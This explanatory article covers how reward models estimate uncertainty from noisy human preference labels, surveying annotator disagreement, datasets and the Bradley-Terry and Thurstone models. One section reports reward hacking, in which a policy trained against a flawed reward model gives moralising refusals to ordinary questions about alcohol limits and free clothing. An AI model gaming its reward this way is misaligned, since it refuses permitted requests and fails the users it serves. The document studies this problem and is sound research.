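# Whether uncertain reward models capture the noise in human preference data

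## Preference labels, reward models and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train it on human choices, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. After training on many thousands of these choices, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the standard ways of making language models helpful and safe.

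People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and a reward model learns from only a small sample of the choices they could have made. Its scores are therefore uncertain, and researchers have proposed methods for estimating the uncertainty of each score. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, claimed that the existing methods lacked a theoretical foundation and missed the uncertainty that comes from the preference data itself. Judging that claim requires knowing how a reward model works and what the two kinds of uncertainty are.

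### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response a person preferred. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, uses three training sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. In the smallest, an AI system supplied the labels instead of people. The usual format stores each pair as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so the record doesn't show whether 99 people in 100 would have made the same choice or only 51.

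That missing number is the preference probability, the share of labellers who would prefer the first response if many people labelled the pair. To get from scores to probabilities, nearly all reward models rely on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single number, its reward r, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

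The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so about 73 in 100 labellers should choose A. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27.

This formula can be derived from a model of how labellers choose. Suppose that each response has some true quality, that a labeller's impression of it is that quality plus a random error, and that the labeller picks the response that makes the better impression. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread for every response, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this kind. The model therefore allows for noisy labellers, but it assumes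 that all responses are equally hard to judge. Several newer reward models drop that assumption.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that returns one number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of the logistic loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

With a gap of 1 in favour of the chosen response, the loss is 0.31. With the same gap in favour of the rejected response, it is 1.31. Suppose 100 people label one pair and 73 of them choose A. The average loss over those labels is lowest when the gap in favour of A is log(73/27), or about 1. If the labellers split 50 to 50, the lowest possible average loss is 0.69, at a gap of 0. Disagreement among labellers therefore brings the two rewards closer together, even in an ordinary reward model with no uncertainty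 estimate.

When each pair has only one label, the loss on that label keeps falling as the reward gap grows in favor of the preferred response. A model that could fit each pair separately would therefore make every gap very large and every prediction nearly certain. Any limit on the gaps comes from using the same parameters for all pairs, because similar pairs with opposite labels then keep each other's gaps down.

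### Training against the score

The language model under training is the policy, written π. For each prompt x it produces responses y with certain probabilities, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts those probabilities towards responses with high reward. The usual objective, to be made as large as possible, is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, normally the language model as it was before this stage of training. The divergence is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference would hardly ever give. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

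For any one prompt, the best policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the first has a reward higher by 1. The best policy gives the first response 73% of the time with β = 1, and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a modest reward gap almost entirely determines which response the policy gives, and an error of the same size in the reward has just as large an effect.

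Reward models commonly make errors. Sun and colleagues trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on top of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. It ranked the better response higher in 95% of the ordinary chat pairs but in only 49% of the pairs in the "Chat Hard" category, no better than guessing.

During training, a policy tries many responses and shifts towards those that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy's reward-model score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a user asks how much alcohol one can drink per day. The policy trained against the standard reward model answers that the question violates principles of personal responsibility and public health, then lists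 legal consequences. Asked how to get clothes for free, it lectures the user against taking things without permission. Presumably the reward model had learned that cautious, moralising refusals tend to win comparisons, and the policy learned to give them even where they made no sense. These are two selected examples, but the same experiment also provides more systematic evidence. Sun and colleagues trained a second reward model on a separate half of the preference data and used it only to evaluate the policy. The policy's score from this second model rose at first, then fell from around step 1,500. The second model may share some of the errors it is supposed to detect, so the experiment probably understates the problem if anything.

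If uncertainty estimates could show which of a reward model's scores are unreliable, developers could subtract a penalty from those scores or leave them out of training. They could also spend their labelling budget on the pairs where a new label would teach the model most. *RewardUQ* lists work on all of these uses.

### Why rewards for different prompts are not comparable

Adding 5 to the reward of every possible response to a prompt leaves the gaps between those rewards unchanged, so the preference probabilities and the loss stay the same. The constant can differ between prompts, so adding 5 for one prompt and subtracting 40 for another would fit the preference data exactly as well. These shifts don't change the optimal policy either, because for a given prompt the constant adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does.

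Preference labels determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The zero point for each prompt depends on other factors, such as the network's architecture and random starting weights. A reward of 3 for an answer about cooking and a reward of 1 for an answer about tax law therefore do not mean that the cooking answer is better.

This matters because many uncertainty methods use the rewards themselves, not just the gaps between them. Suppose two separately trained models score the same two responses, the first model at 1 and 0, the second at 6 and 5. Both predict a probability of 0.73 that the first response is preferred, and they agree completely on everything the data can test. Yet their rewards for the first response, 1 and 6, have a standard deviation of about 3.5, which would wrongly suggest strong disagreement if read as a measure of uncertainty.

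*RewardUQ* describes the usual remedy as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. The trainer adds a term to the loss, proportional to (r_chosen + r_rejected)², which pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. Both models in the example would then move towards 0.5 and −0.5, and the spurious spread would vanish. But this is only a convention. It pulls two excellent answers to one prompt and two dreadful answers to another towards the same average reward of zero, because the comparisons contain no information that distinguishes the two pairs. Any uncertainty score that compares rewards across prompts therefore depends on this arbitrary choice.

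### Two coins

Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains however much data of the same kind one collects. For example, if a fair coin lands heads 503 times in 1,000 tosses, we can estimate the chance of heads to within about three percentage points, but the results don't help us predict the next toss, and neither would another 100,000 tosses.

A second coin, whose bias is unknown, lands heads on both of its first two tosses. A fair coin does this one time in four. Someone who initially thought every bias equally likely should still allow for a probability of heads anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.99. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from having little data and shrinks as data grows. It can exist even when the outcome is certain, since the coin may have heads on both sides without the observer knowing.

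Before anyone tossed the second coin, the sensible forecast was 50% heads, the same as for the fair coin. A single probability therefore cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from an untested one.

The same holds for preference pairs. A pair on which 50 of 100 labellers prefer each response is like the fair coin. Those 100 labels only place the preference probability between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Ten thousand more labellers would narrow that range, but the next person's choice would be just as hard to predict. A pair of an unfamiliar kind is like the barely tossed coin. Suppose a reward model trained on casual English chat scores two answers to a question on Japanese contract law. Lawyers might agree on the better answer 98 times in 100, but the model has no good basis for ranking the two answers. If it returns a gap near zero, its predicted preference probability is about 0.5, the same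 as for the evenly split pair. It may also return a large gap in the wrong direction, which is worse. Training on labelled pairs from contract law would fix the model's lack of knowledge, whereas more labels would do almost nothing to make choices on the evenly split pair predictable.

The phrase "of the same sort" matters in that last sentence. Suppose the 50 people who chose the first response had been told to reward helpfulness and the 50 who chose the second had been told to avoid harm. If the dataset recorded those instructions, the even split would become two sets of nearly unanimous labels. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for facts that shape a label but are missing from the model's input. The noise that hidden context causes is irreducible only while the input omits those facts.

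Writers on reward models differ in how they separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Sun and colleagues link aleatoric uncertainty to inconsistent labelling and epistemic uncertainty to inputs from outside the training distribution. Their definition of epistemic uncertainty is narrower than the coin definition, since a model can also have too little data on a familiar kind of prompt. *RewardUQ* follows the broader usage, and formal versions of that usage split the total uncertainty into two terms.

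### The claim and its two parts

In the abstract of the version dated 7 April 2025, Sun and colleagues argue that existing uncertain reward models "often lack systematic or theoretical foundations" and fail to model "the uncertainty intrinsically emerging from preference data". As a result, they say, such models cannot prevent reward hacking over a long training run. They repeat the criticism in the introduction, where they object to "simplistic averaging" and "ad-hoc balancing strategies". They propose replacing the single reward with a bell curve whose width the model learns from ordinary preference pairs.

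The abstract of a later version omits that sentence. The related-work section still contains a similar criticism, which in the April version is that earlier methods need additional data or assume a heuristic form for the reward distribution, and so fail to capture the uncertainty in the preferences.

The criticized methods take different approaches. One fits a reward distribution to annotators' scores. Another trains a reward model with several output heads and balances the ordinary reward against the lowest one. A third adds artificial preference pairs to the training set, and a fourth separates the reward for quality from the reward for length. The last two are ways of making a point score more robust. As Sun and colleagues describe them, neither produces an uncertainty estimate, so their failure to capture the noise is not a serious fault.

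Others share part of this criticism. Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *PRISM*, object that a single score mixes legitimate differences of preference with uncertainty about the judgement. *RewardUQ* says, more mildly, that researchers have adopted uncertainty methods without comparing them thoroughly, and that the theory of epistemic uncertainty in reward models is under-explored. It also classes the model of Sun and colleagues as mean-variance estimation, along with work from 2024, which casts doubt on the idea that all earlier work had missed the noise.

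The claim has two parts, and they need separate answers.

One question is whether the methods capture the noise, meaning that a method's uncertainty score rises on pairs that divide people and stays low on pairs that are merely unfamiliar. Whether a method should do this depends on where one thinks the noise lies. Under the standard Bradley–Terry assumption, as *RewardUQ* explains, all the randomness in the labels comes from the final choice between two responses, and the reward itself is not random. A method that estimates only how well the data determine the reward therefore leaves out the label noise on purpose, because the preference probability already accounts for it. Someone who thinks the reward itself varies from person to person or reading to reading will consider this omission a failure.

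The other part is whether a method has a theoretical basis, meaning that its uncertainty score follows from stated assumptions about how the labels arise. A method can have such a basis and still not respond to disagreement at all. One method in *RewardUQ* puts a prior probability distribution on the weights of the reward model's last layer and approximates which weights remain plausible after training. The theory is standard statistics, and the method estimates epistemic uncertainty. Some researchers instead use the gap between two ordinary point scores as their measure. They don't model uncertainty in the reward, but a well-fitted gap does shrink as labellers split more evenly.

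## Measuring how far annotators disagree

To check whether an uncertainty score rises on pairs that people disagree about, researchers first need to know which pairs those are. The direct way to find out is to ask several people about the same pair, but few public datasets include such repeated labels. In those that do, two labellers disagree on a fifth to a half of the pairs, depending on the task, the people and, to a surprising degree, how researchers count ties.

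### Why people choose differently

Some disagreements are slips. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same exchange more than once in the PRISM Alignment Dataset, a 2024 collection of rated chats unrelated to the paper of the same name by Zhou and colleagues. One annotator gave a reply that merely repeated the user's prompt 47 points on one occasion and 1 point on another, presumably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.

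Other disagreements arise when two answers are about equally good. Small things then tip the choice, and the same person may choose differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Over 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, though the sample is small and the true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%. Someone who picks their favoured response 80% of the time on each occasion would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Choices that people had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of their model tests.

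Careful labellers also disagree, often because the prompt can be read in two ways. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduces itself as a reliable database, while the other acts as the server and prints a command prompt. Sometimes the prompt is clear, but people want different things from the answer. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which answer was better.

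People also disagree because they hold different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a chatbot to affirm their faith, and others would want a secular answer. The team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among four responses to everyday requests. In every country, substantial numbers leaned towards each side of two well-known divides in the World Values Survey, between traditional and secular values and between security and self-expression.

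### How many labels it takes

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out the assumption behind most measurements of disagreement, that each label is one random draw from the whole population. If the preference probability is p and there are n independent labels, the observed share has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a pair that splits people evenly, p = 0.5 and the standard error is 0.5 with one label, about 0.22 with five and 0.05 with a hundred. A single label always gives an observed share of 0 or 1, so for this pair it misses by 0.5 every time. A unanimous vote of five doesn't prove that a pair is uncontroversial, because five labellers will all agree by chance on one in 16 evenly split pairs, and on about a third of pairs where the true split is 80 to 20.

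Measuring disagreement precisely takes many labels, because halving the error requires four times as many. HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2025, holds 40,476 pairs with three to five labels on each. Collecting a hundred labels on each pair would require about four million judgments, and the dataset's rules call for a short written justification with each one.

The average level of disagreement across a dataset takes far fewer labels to measure. If a fraction p of people prefer one response in a pair, two random labellers choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), so two labels on each of 10,000 pairs give the average disagreement rate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. That average doesn't show where the disagreement lies. A rate of 30% could mean that every pair splits people about 82 to 18, or that 60% of the pairs split people evenly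 while everyone agrees on the rest.

A third label on each pair wouldn't separate these two cases, because all three labellers would agree on 55% of pairs in both. A fourth label would separate them, because about 13.5% of pairs would show a two-two split in the first case and 22.5% in the second. Anyone testing an uncertainty score needs to tell the two cases apart, since the score is supposed to pick out the contested pairs.

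### Agreement rates in recent datasets

*SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of language models' social skills, had three annotators judge each comparison using four labels, one of them a tie. All three agreed on 39% of the comparisons, two of three agreed on 53%, and on 8% each gave a different label. The paper calls this a high level of consistency because uniform random guessing would produce full agreement only 6% of the time. Beating random guessing is weak evidence of consistency, though, and the same figures imply that two annotators picked at random gave the same label about 57% of the time.

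In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on close to 80% of 300 sampled pairs, above the 60% to 75% that researchers usually report. Language models that labelled the same pairs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, so a dataset with AI labels can look much less noisy than people's preferences are.

The way researchers handle ties can change the result more than the choice of dataset does. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), an independent researcher's re-analysis, shows this with MultiPref, a 2024 dataset of 10,461 comparisons. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair, and any of them could call it a tie. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so half the pairs had no expert majority without a rule for breaking the split. Jha tried several rules and counted how often the experts and the crowd then chose opposite winners. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%,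 depending on the rule.

To avoid choosing a rule, Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and crowd workers still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Since these are the easier pairs, he treats 9.2% as a minimum.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets seldom let annotators say they have no preference. An annotator who sees no difference between two responses must then guess, and the dataset records that guess the same way as a firm preference.

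Measured disagreement also depends on which responses annotators compare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 language models in the usual way. Depending on the value, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer that leaned towards traditional values or towards security. Annotators can't show that they disagree about a value if all the answers take the same side. When the team instead prompted a model to write four answers with diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset with 2,582 prompts that were each labelled by at least ten people. With ten labels, the estimated share of people who prefer an answer still has a standard error of about 0.16 when opinion is evenly split.

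### What people disagreed about in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) is the most detailed study of why annotators disagree, though its data and models are now a few years old. It uses MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 pairs. Both datasets had been published with only combined labels, and the team released the individual ones with the creators' support.

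Four people labelled each MultiPref pair and could mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and a difference of one point counted as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

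The team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
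| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Errors, the category closest to what people usually mean by noise, played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes, such as how long or technical an answer should be, or how to read a vague prompt, influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. The percentages are approximate. Three members of the team independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.

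### Reward models and AI judges on disputed pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on top of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and tested them on held-out pairs. The model trained on majority labels from MultiPref was slightly more confident on the pairs that divided annotators most. Its average preference probability for the response it favoured was 0.79 on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, 0.80 on diverging pairs, and 0.82 on pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

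Training on every individual label lowered the three averages to 0.67, 0.66 and 0.69. The model became less confident overall but still didn't separate disputed pairs from the others. HelpSteer2 showed a small difference in the right direction, 0.72 against 0.68.

This result limits how well we can expect the reward gap to reflect disagreement. Conflicting labels narrow the gap on training pairs, but on a new pair the model has to recognise from the text alone that people would disagree, and these models mostly couldn't.

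As a remedy, the team proposed a model that predicts a bell curve of rewards for each response, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Imagine drawing one reward from each curve and subtracting. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 stands for a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 for a slight preference for the first response, and anything above 1.5 for a significant one, with negative differences favouring the second response in the same way. The two curves therefore give a probability for every possible label, and training moves those probabilities towards the shares of annotators who chose each label. (During training the method also treats the two rewards as correlated if many annotators called the pair a tie.)

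Preference strength helps distinguish a contested pair from an even one. Suppose two annotators strongly prefer A and two strongly prefer B. Narrow curves with equal means would predict a tie, which nobody chose, so the model can fit these labels only by making the curves wide. If all four annotators had called the pair a tie, narrow curves would fit well. A dataset that records only winners would not show this difference.

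The team scored each pair by |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on 500 separate examples. A low value suggests that annotators disagreed. They evaluated this method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random undisputed one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels, with the size of the reward gap used to detect disputes, scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. The new model scored 0.62 and 0.58, and it picked the preferred response as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models. A variant that predicts the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but was slightly less accurate at picking the preferred response.

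The improvement is real but modest. A detector with an AUROC of 0.62 ranks the wrong pair higher 38 times in 100. The MultiPref test set had only 74 strongly disputed pairs, so the sampling error is roughly 0.04. An earlier bell-curve model, trained only on which response won, scored 0.55 and 0.57, and its accuracy on MultiPref fell to 53%, barely better than guessing.

Language models used as judges also failed to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. With a standard judging prompt, the judge declared a winner on 73% of the MultiPref pairs with high agreement and on 74% of the diverging ones. When annotators disagreed over whether to answer a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A model that refuses such requests as a matter of policy would lose points in this kind of evaluation, even though people disagree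 about the policy.

### What majority votes throw away

The usual way to prepare preference data is to collect a few labels per pair and keep the majority choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer A. A majority of five labellers will favour A about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 labellers about 98% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these majority labels would learn a reward gap of about 0.8 with five labellers and almost 4 with 101, when the gap that matches the population is 0.4. Adding labellers makes the distortion worse, because the model learns the probability that a majority prefers A instead of the share of people who do.

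Keeping one random label per pair avoids this distortion. Across many similar pairs, the single labels still occur in the right proportions, and a model can learn from them. But single labels don't show how much annotators disagreed on each pair, so they can't be used to check an uncertainty score, and they can't by themselves separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Most public data takes this form. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues, both HH, Anthropic's widely used 2022 dataset, and the PRISM Alignment Dataset have one annotator per prompt. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to exclude many open datasets because it needed at least two judgments per response to estimate how annotators split.

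Other datasets collect evidence of disagreement and then filter it out. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. They kept the three labels on each pair that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they credit partly to the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. But if a pair splits the population exactly in half, with everyone choosing "better" (−2 or 2) for one side or the other, at least three of any five labels must match, so the filter keeps three matching labels and the pair enters the dataset as unanimous.

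*HPSv3* (2025) presents a model of people's preferences among images. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in its main dataset, enough to estimate many splits reasonably well, but the model was trained only on pairs with more than 95% annotator confidence. This filter makes sense for a developer who wants a clean ranking signal, but it removes nearly all contested pairs, so no uncertainty method can learn the noise from the remaining data.

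### Whether "noise" is the right word

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the standard view that every rater's label is a noisy sample of the same stable preference, so averaging enough labels gets close to the truth. There is some support for this view. When Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by expert labels and then by crowd labels, the rankings were identical, despite the disagreement on individual pairs. Defenders can also point out that "noise" in the statistical sense means any variation that the model's input can't predict, and doesn't imply that raters were careless.

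Zhang, Wang and colleagues object that most of the disagreement they found reflects what people want, and that a model trained to treat it as error learns to serve one group. Jha's data supports a second objection. When two experts agree with each other and two crowd workers agree on the opposite answer, more labels from the crowd would only confirm the crowd's view, so the average depends on whom the developer hired. Jha's rankings were also identical partly because he compared few models. He estimates that switching from experts to crowd workers would almost certainly reorder a ranking of 20 models.

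Ghafouri and colleagues argue instead that some labels have no preference behind them at all. They compared scores that the same person gave to very similar prompts and responses. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in the PRISM Alignment Dataset and in 36% of cases in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One person rated an exchange of "Hello" and a friendly greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

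In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent ones. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Random errors around a shared opinion should largely cancel out, but these did not. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

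Ghafouri and colleagues consider the strongest reply, that a richer statistical model with separate parameters for each annotator could account for all this. They answer that labels with no opinion behind them should be removed and minority opinions kept, but that a single noise term treats both alike. They leave open whether filtering labels this way produces better reward models.

The statistical meaning of "noise" is the useful one for measuring aleatoric uncertainty. But the word does harm when developers take it as a reason to delete minority labels, and it hides the distinction between mistakes and differences in taste, which call for different remedies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked some of the same people twice, which helps to tell the two apart. Two people with identical tastes and the same rate of mistakes would agree with each other as often as each agrees with their own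 earlier choice. If different people agree with each other less often than they agree with themselves, the gap comes from differences between them.

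## What pairwise choices can and cannot separate

Most preference data consists of single anonymous choices. Without further assumptions, an uncertainty estimate that a reward model learns from these choices can reflect only the preference probability, not the reasons behind it.

### Splitting the uncertainty of a prediction

Suppose a researcher has five reward models that fit the training data about equally well. Each model θ gives its own preference probability p_θ for a new pair. Let Y be the next label, equal to 1 if the labeller prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. *RewardUQ* sets out two standard ways of dividing the total uncertainty about Y, which it credits to work by Depeweg and colleagues in 2018:

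variance of Y = variance of p_θ across the models + average of p_θ(1 − p_θ)

entropy of Y = mutual information between Y and θ + average entropy of p_θ

The left-hand sides use the average of the five predictions. In both lines, the middle term measures how much the models disagree, and researchers read it as the epistemic part. The last term measures the randomness that each model predicts, which is the aleatoric part. The entropy of a probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome 0.

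| | All five models predict 0.5 | The models predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric entropy | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| Epistemic entropy | 0 | 0.42 bits |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.25 | 0.122 |
| Epistemic variance | 0 | 0.128 |

The average prediction does not distinguish the two pairs. In the left-hand column, the models agree that the next label is a toss-up. In the right-hand column, four of the five are confident, two in each direction, and more training data should show which of them are wrong.

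The formulas' results depend on which models the researcher supplies. If all five models have the same blind spot and predict 0.5 for a question on contract law, the formulas count the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, even though a lawyer could have settled the question. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a similar failure on a simple two-outcome problem with a large training set. An ensemble and another common type of probabilistic classifier both gave low uncertainty estimates in a region where their predictions didn't match the true probabilities.

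The arithmetic is also the same whatever θ stands for. Suppose the five predictions in the right-hand column belong to five equally large groups of labellers with different tastes, instead of five candidate models. The middle term is still 0.42 bits, but it now measures how much one would learn about the next label from knowing which group the labeller belongs to. If the dataset doesn't record who the labellers are, more data of the same kind will never remove those 0.42 bits, so they belong with the aleatoric part. Interpreting the two terms therefore requires first deciding which quantities are random and which are fixed but unknown.

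### Two places to put the noise

*RewardUQ* adopts the more common view that rewards are fixed and all the randomness is in how labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited data, the reward gaps would become exactly known while the labels stayed random, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. On this view, an uncertainty score that falls to zero on a heavily labelled 50–50 pair is working correctly.

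The other answer goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that the impression a thing makes varies from one judgement to the next. Each response has a bell curve of possible rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A comparison draws one reward from each curve, and the higher draw wins:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Sun and colleagues use both kinds of randomness at once. Their model draws a reward from each curve and then tosses the Bradley–Terry coin with the gap between the two draws, so the preference probability is the logistic function averaged over all possible gaps. *RewardUQ* describes the effect as smoothing. As the spread of the rewards grows, the curve that turns mean gaps into probabilities flattens, until every comparison comes out near 0.5.

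Two pairs of answers can each split people 50–50 for different reasons. In one pair, the answers differ by a few words and nobody cares which they get. In the other, a grieving user receives either a devout reply or a secular one, and half the labellers strongly prefer each. A fixed-reward model can fit either pair only with a reward gap of zero, which is enough to predict the next label but doesn't show a developer that half of users will dislike the devout reply. A random-reward model can distinguish the pairs by giving narrow reward distributions to the similar answers and wide ones to the divisive answers. This helps developers who want a language model to avoid polarising answers, provided the reward model can learn the widths from the labels.

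### Many explanations for one probability

In Sun and colleagues' formula, the probability for a pair depends on the gap between the two means and on the sum of the two variances. A gap of 1 with no variance gives a preference probability of 0.73, as does a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of about 2.8 or a gap of 4 with a standard deviation of about 6.2. More labels on the pair would make the estimate of 0.73 more precise but would not help choose among these explanations. Even if the gap were known to have a standard deviation of 2.8, each response might have a standard deviation of 2, or one might have 2.8 and the other none.

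The problem is worse for an evenly split pair, because when the two means are equal, the possible gaps lie symmetrically around zero and the average probability is 0.5 at every width. Training on the devout and secular replies therefore doesn't push the model to widen or narrow their curves. Any width it assigns to such a pair must come from other comparisons.

Comparisons with a third response help reveal the spread in a reward. Suppose that, in the same conversation, everyone gives a bland reply a reward of 0 and a rude one −2, while the reward of the devout reply has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The bland reply beats the rude one 88% of the time, the devout reply beats the rude one about 72% of the time, and the devout and bland replies each win half the time against each other. Fixed rewards cannot produce all three results, because two replies that tie with each other would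 have to beat the rude one equally often. The spread can be detected only through such inconsistencies among comparisons that share responses.

A model would need at least as many such comparisons as it has unknowns. With n responses to a prompt, it has n means and n standard deviations, less one because adding a constant to every mean does not change the preference probabilities. That leaves 2n − 1 unknowns. The responses form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with one preference probability.

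| Responses to the prompt | Unknowns | Preference probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |

Estimating every mean and width from one prompt's comparisons thus takes at least five responses, with every pair compared often enough to estimate its probability well. Even that may not be enough, because if all five means are equal, all ten probabilities are 0.5 whatever the widths are. Datasets usually have only two responses and one yes-or-no label per prompt, which leaves three unknowns and one observation.

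Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that Thurstone's formula has a further ambiguity. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. A standard deviation of 3 is therefore meaningful only in relation to the others.

The logistic coin toss in the model of Sun and colleagues removes this ambiguity in principle, because its noise has a fixed size, but in practice most of the ambiguity remains. If a model has fixed rewards with no variance, doubling every reward and giving every response a standard deviation of 2 changes the predicted probability for any pair by at most about one percentage point. Even where the change is largest, it would take more than 300 labels on a pair to bring the sampling error down to the same size. Pooling thousands of pairs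 could reveal the difference, but only if people's choices follow the logistic curve to within a percentage point, which is doubtful because the curve is assumed for convenience. A reward model can therefore assign a substantial spread to every response when there is none and still fit the data almost equally well.

As a remedy, Fang and colleagues propose supplementing the comparisons with two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for whether it exceeds a low quality threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high one. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of judgements place a response above the low threshold and 16% above the high one, its reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two probabilities determine the mean and standard deviation exactly, for each response separately.

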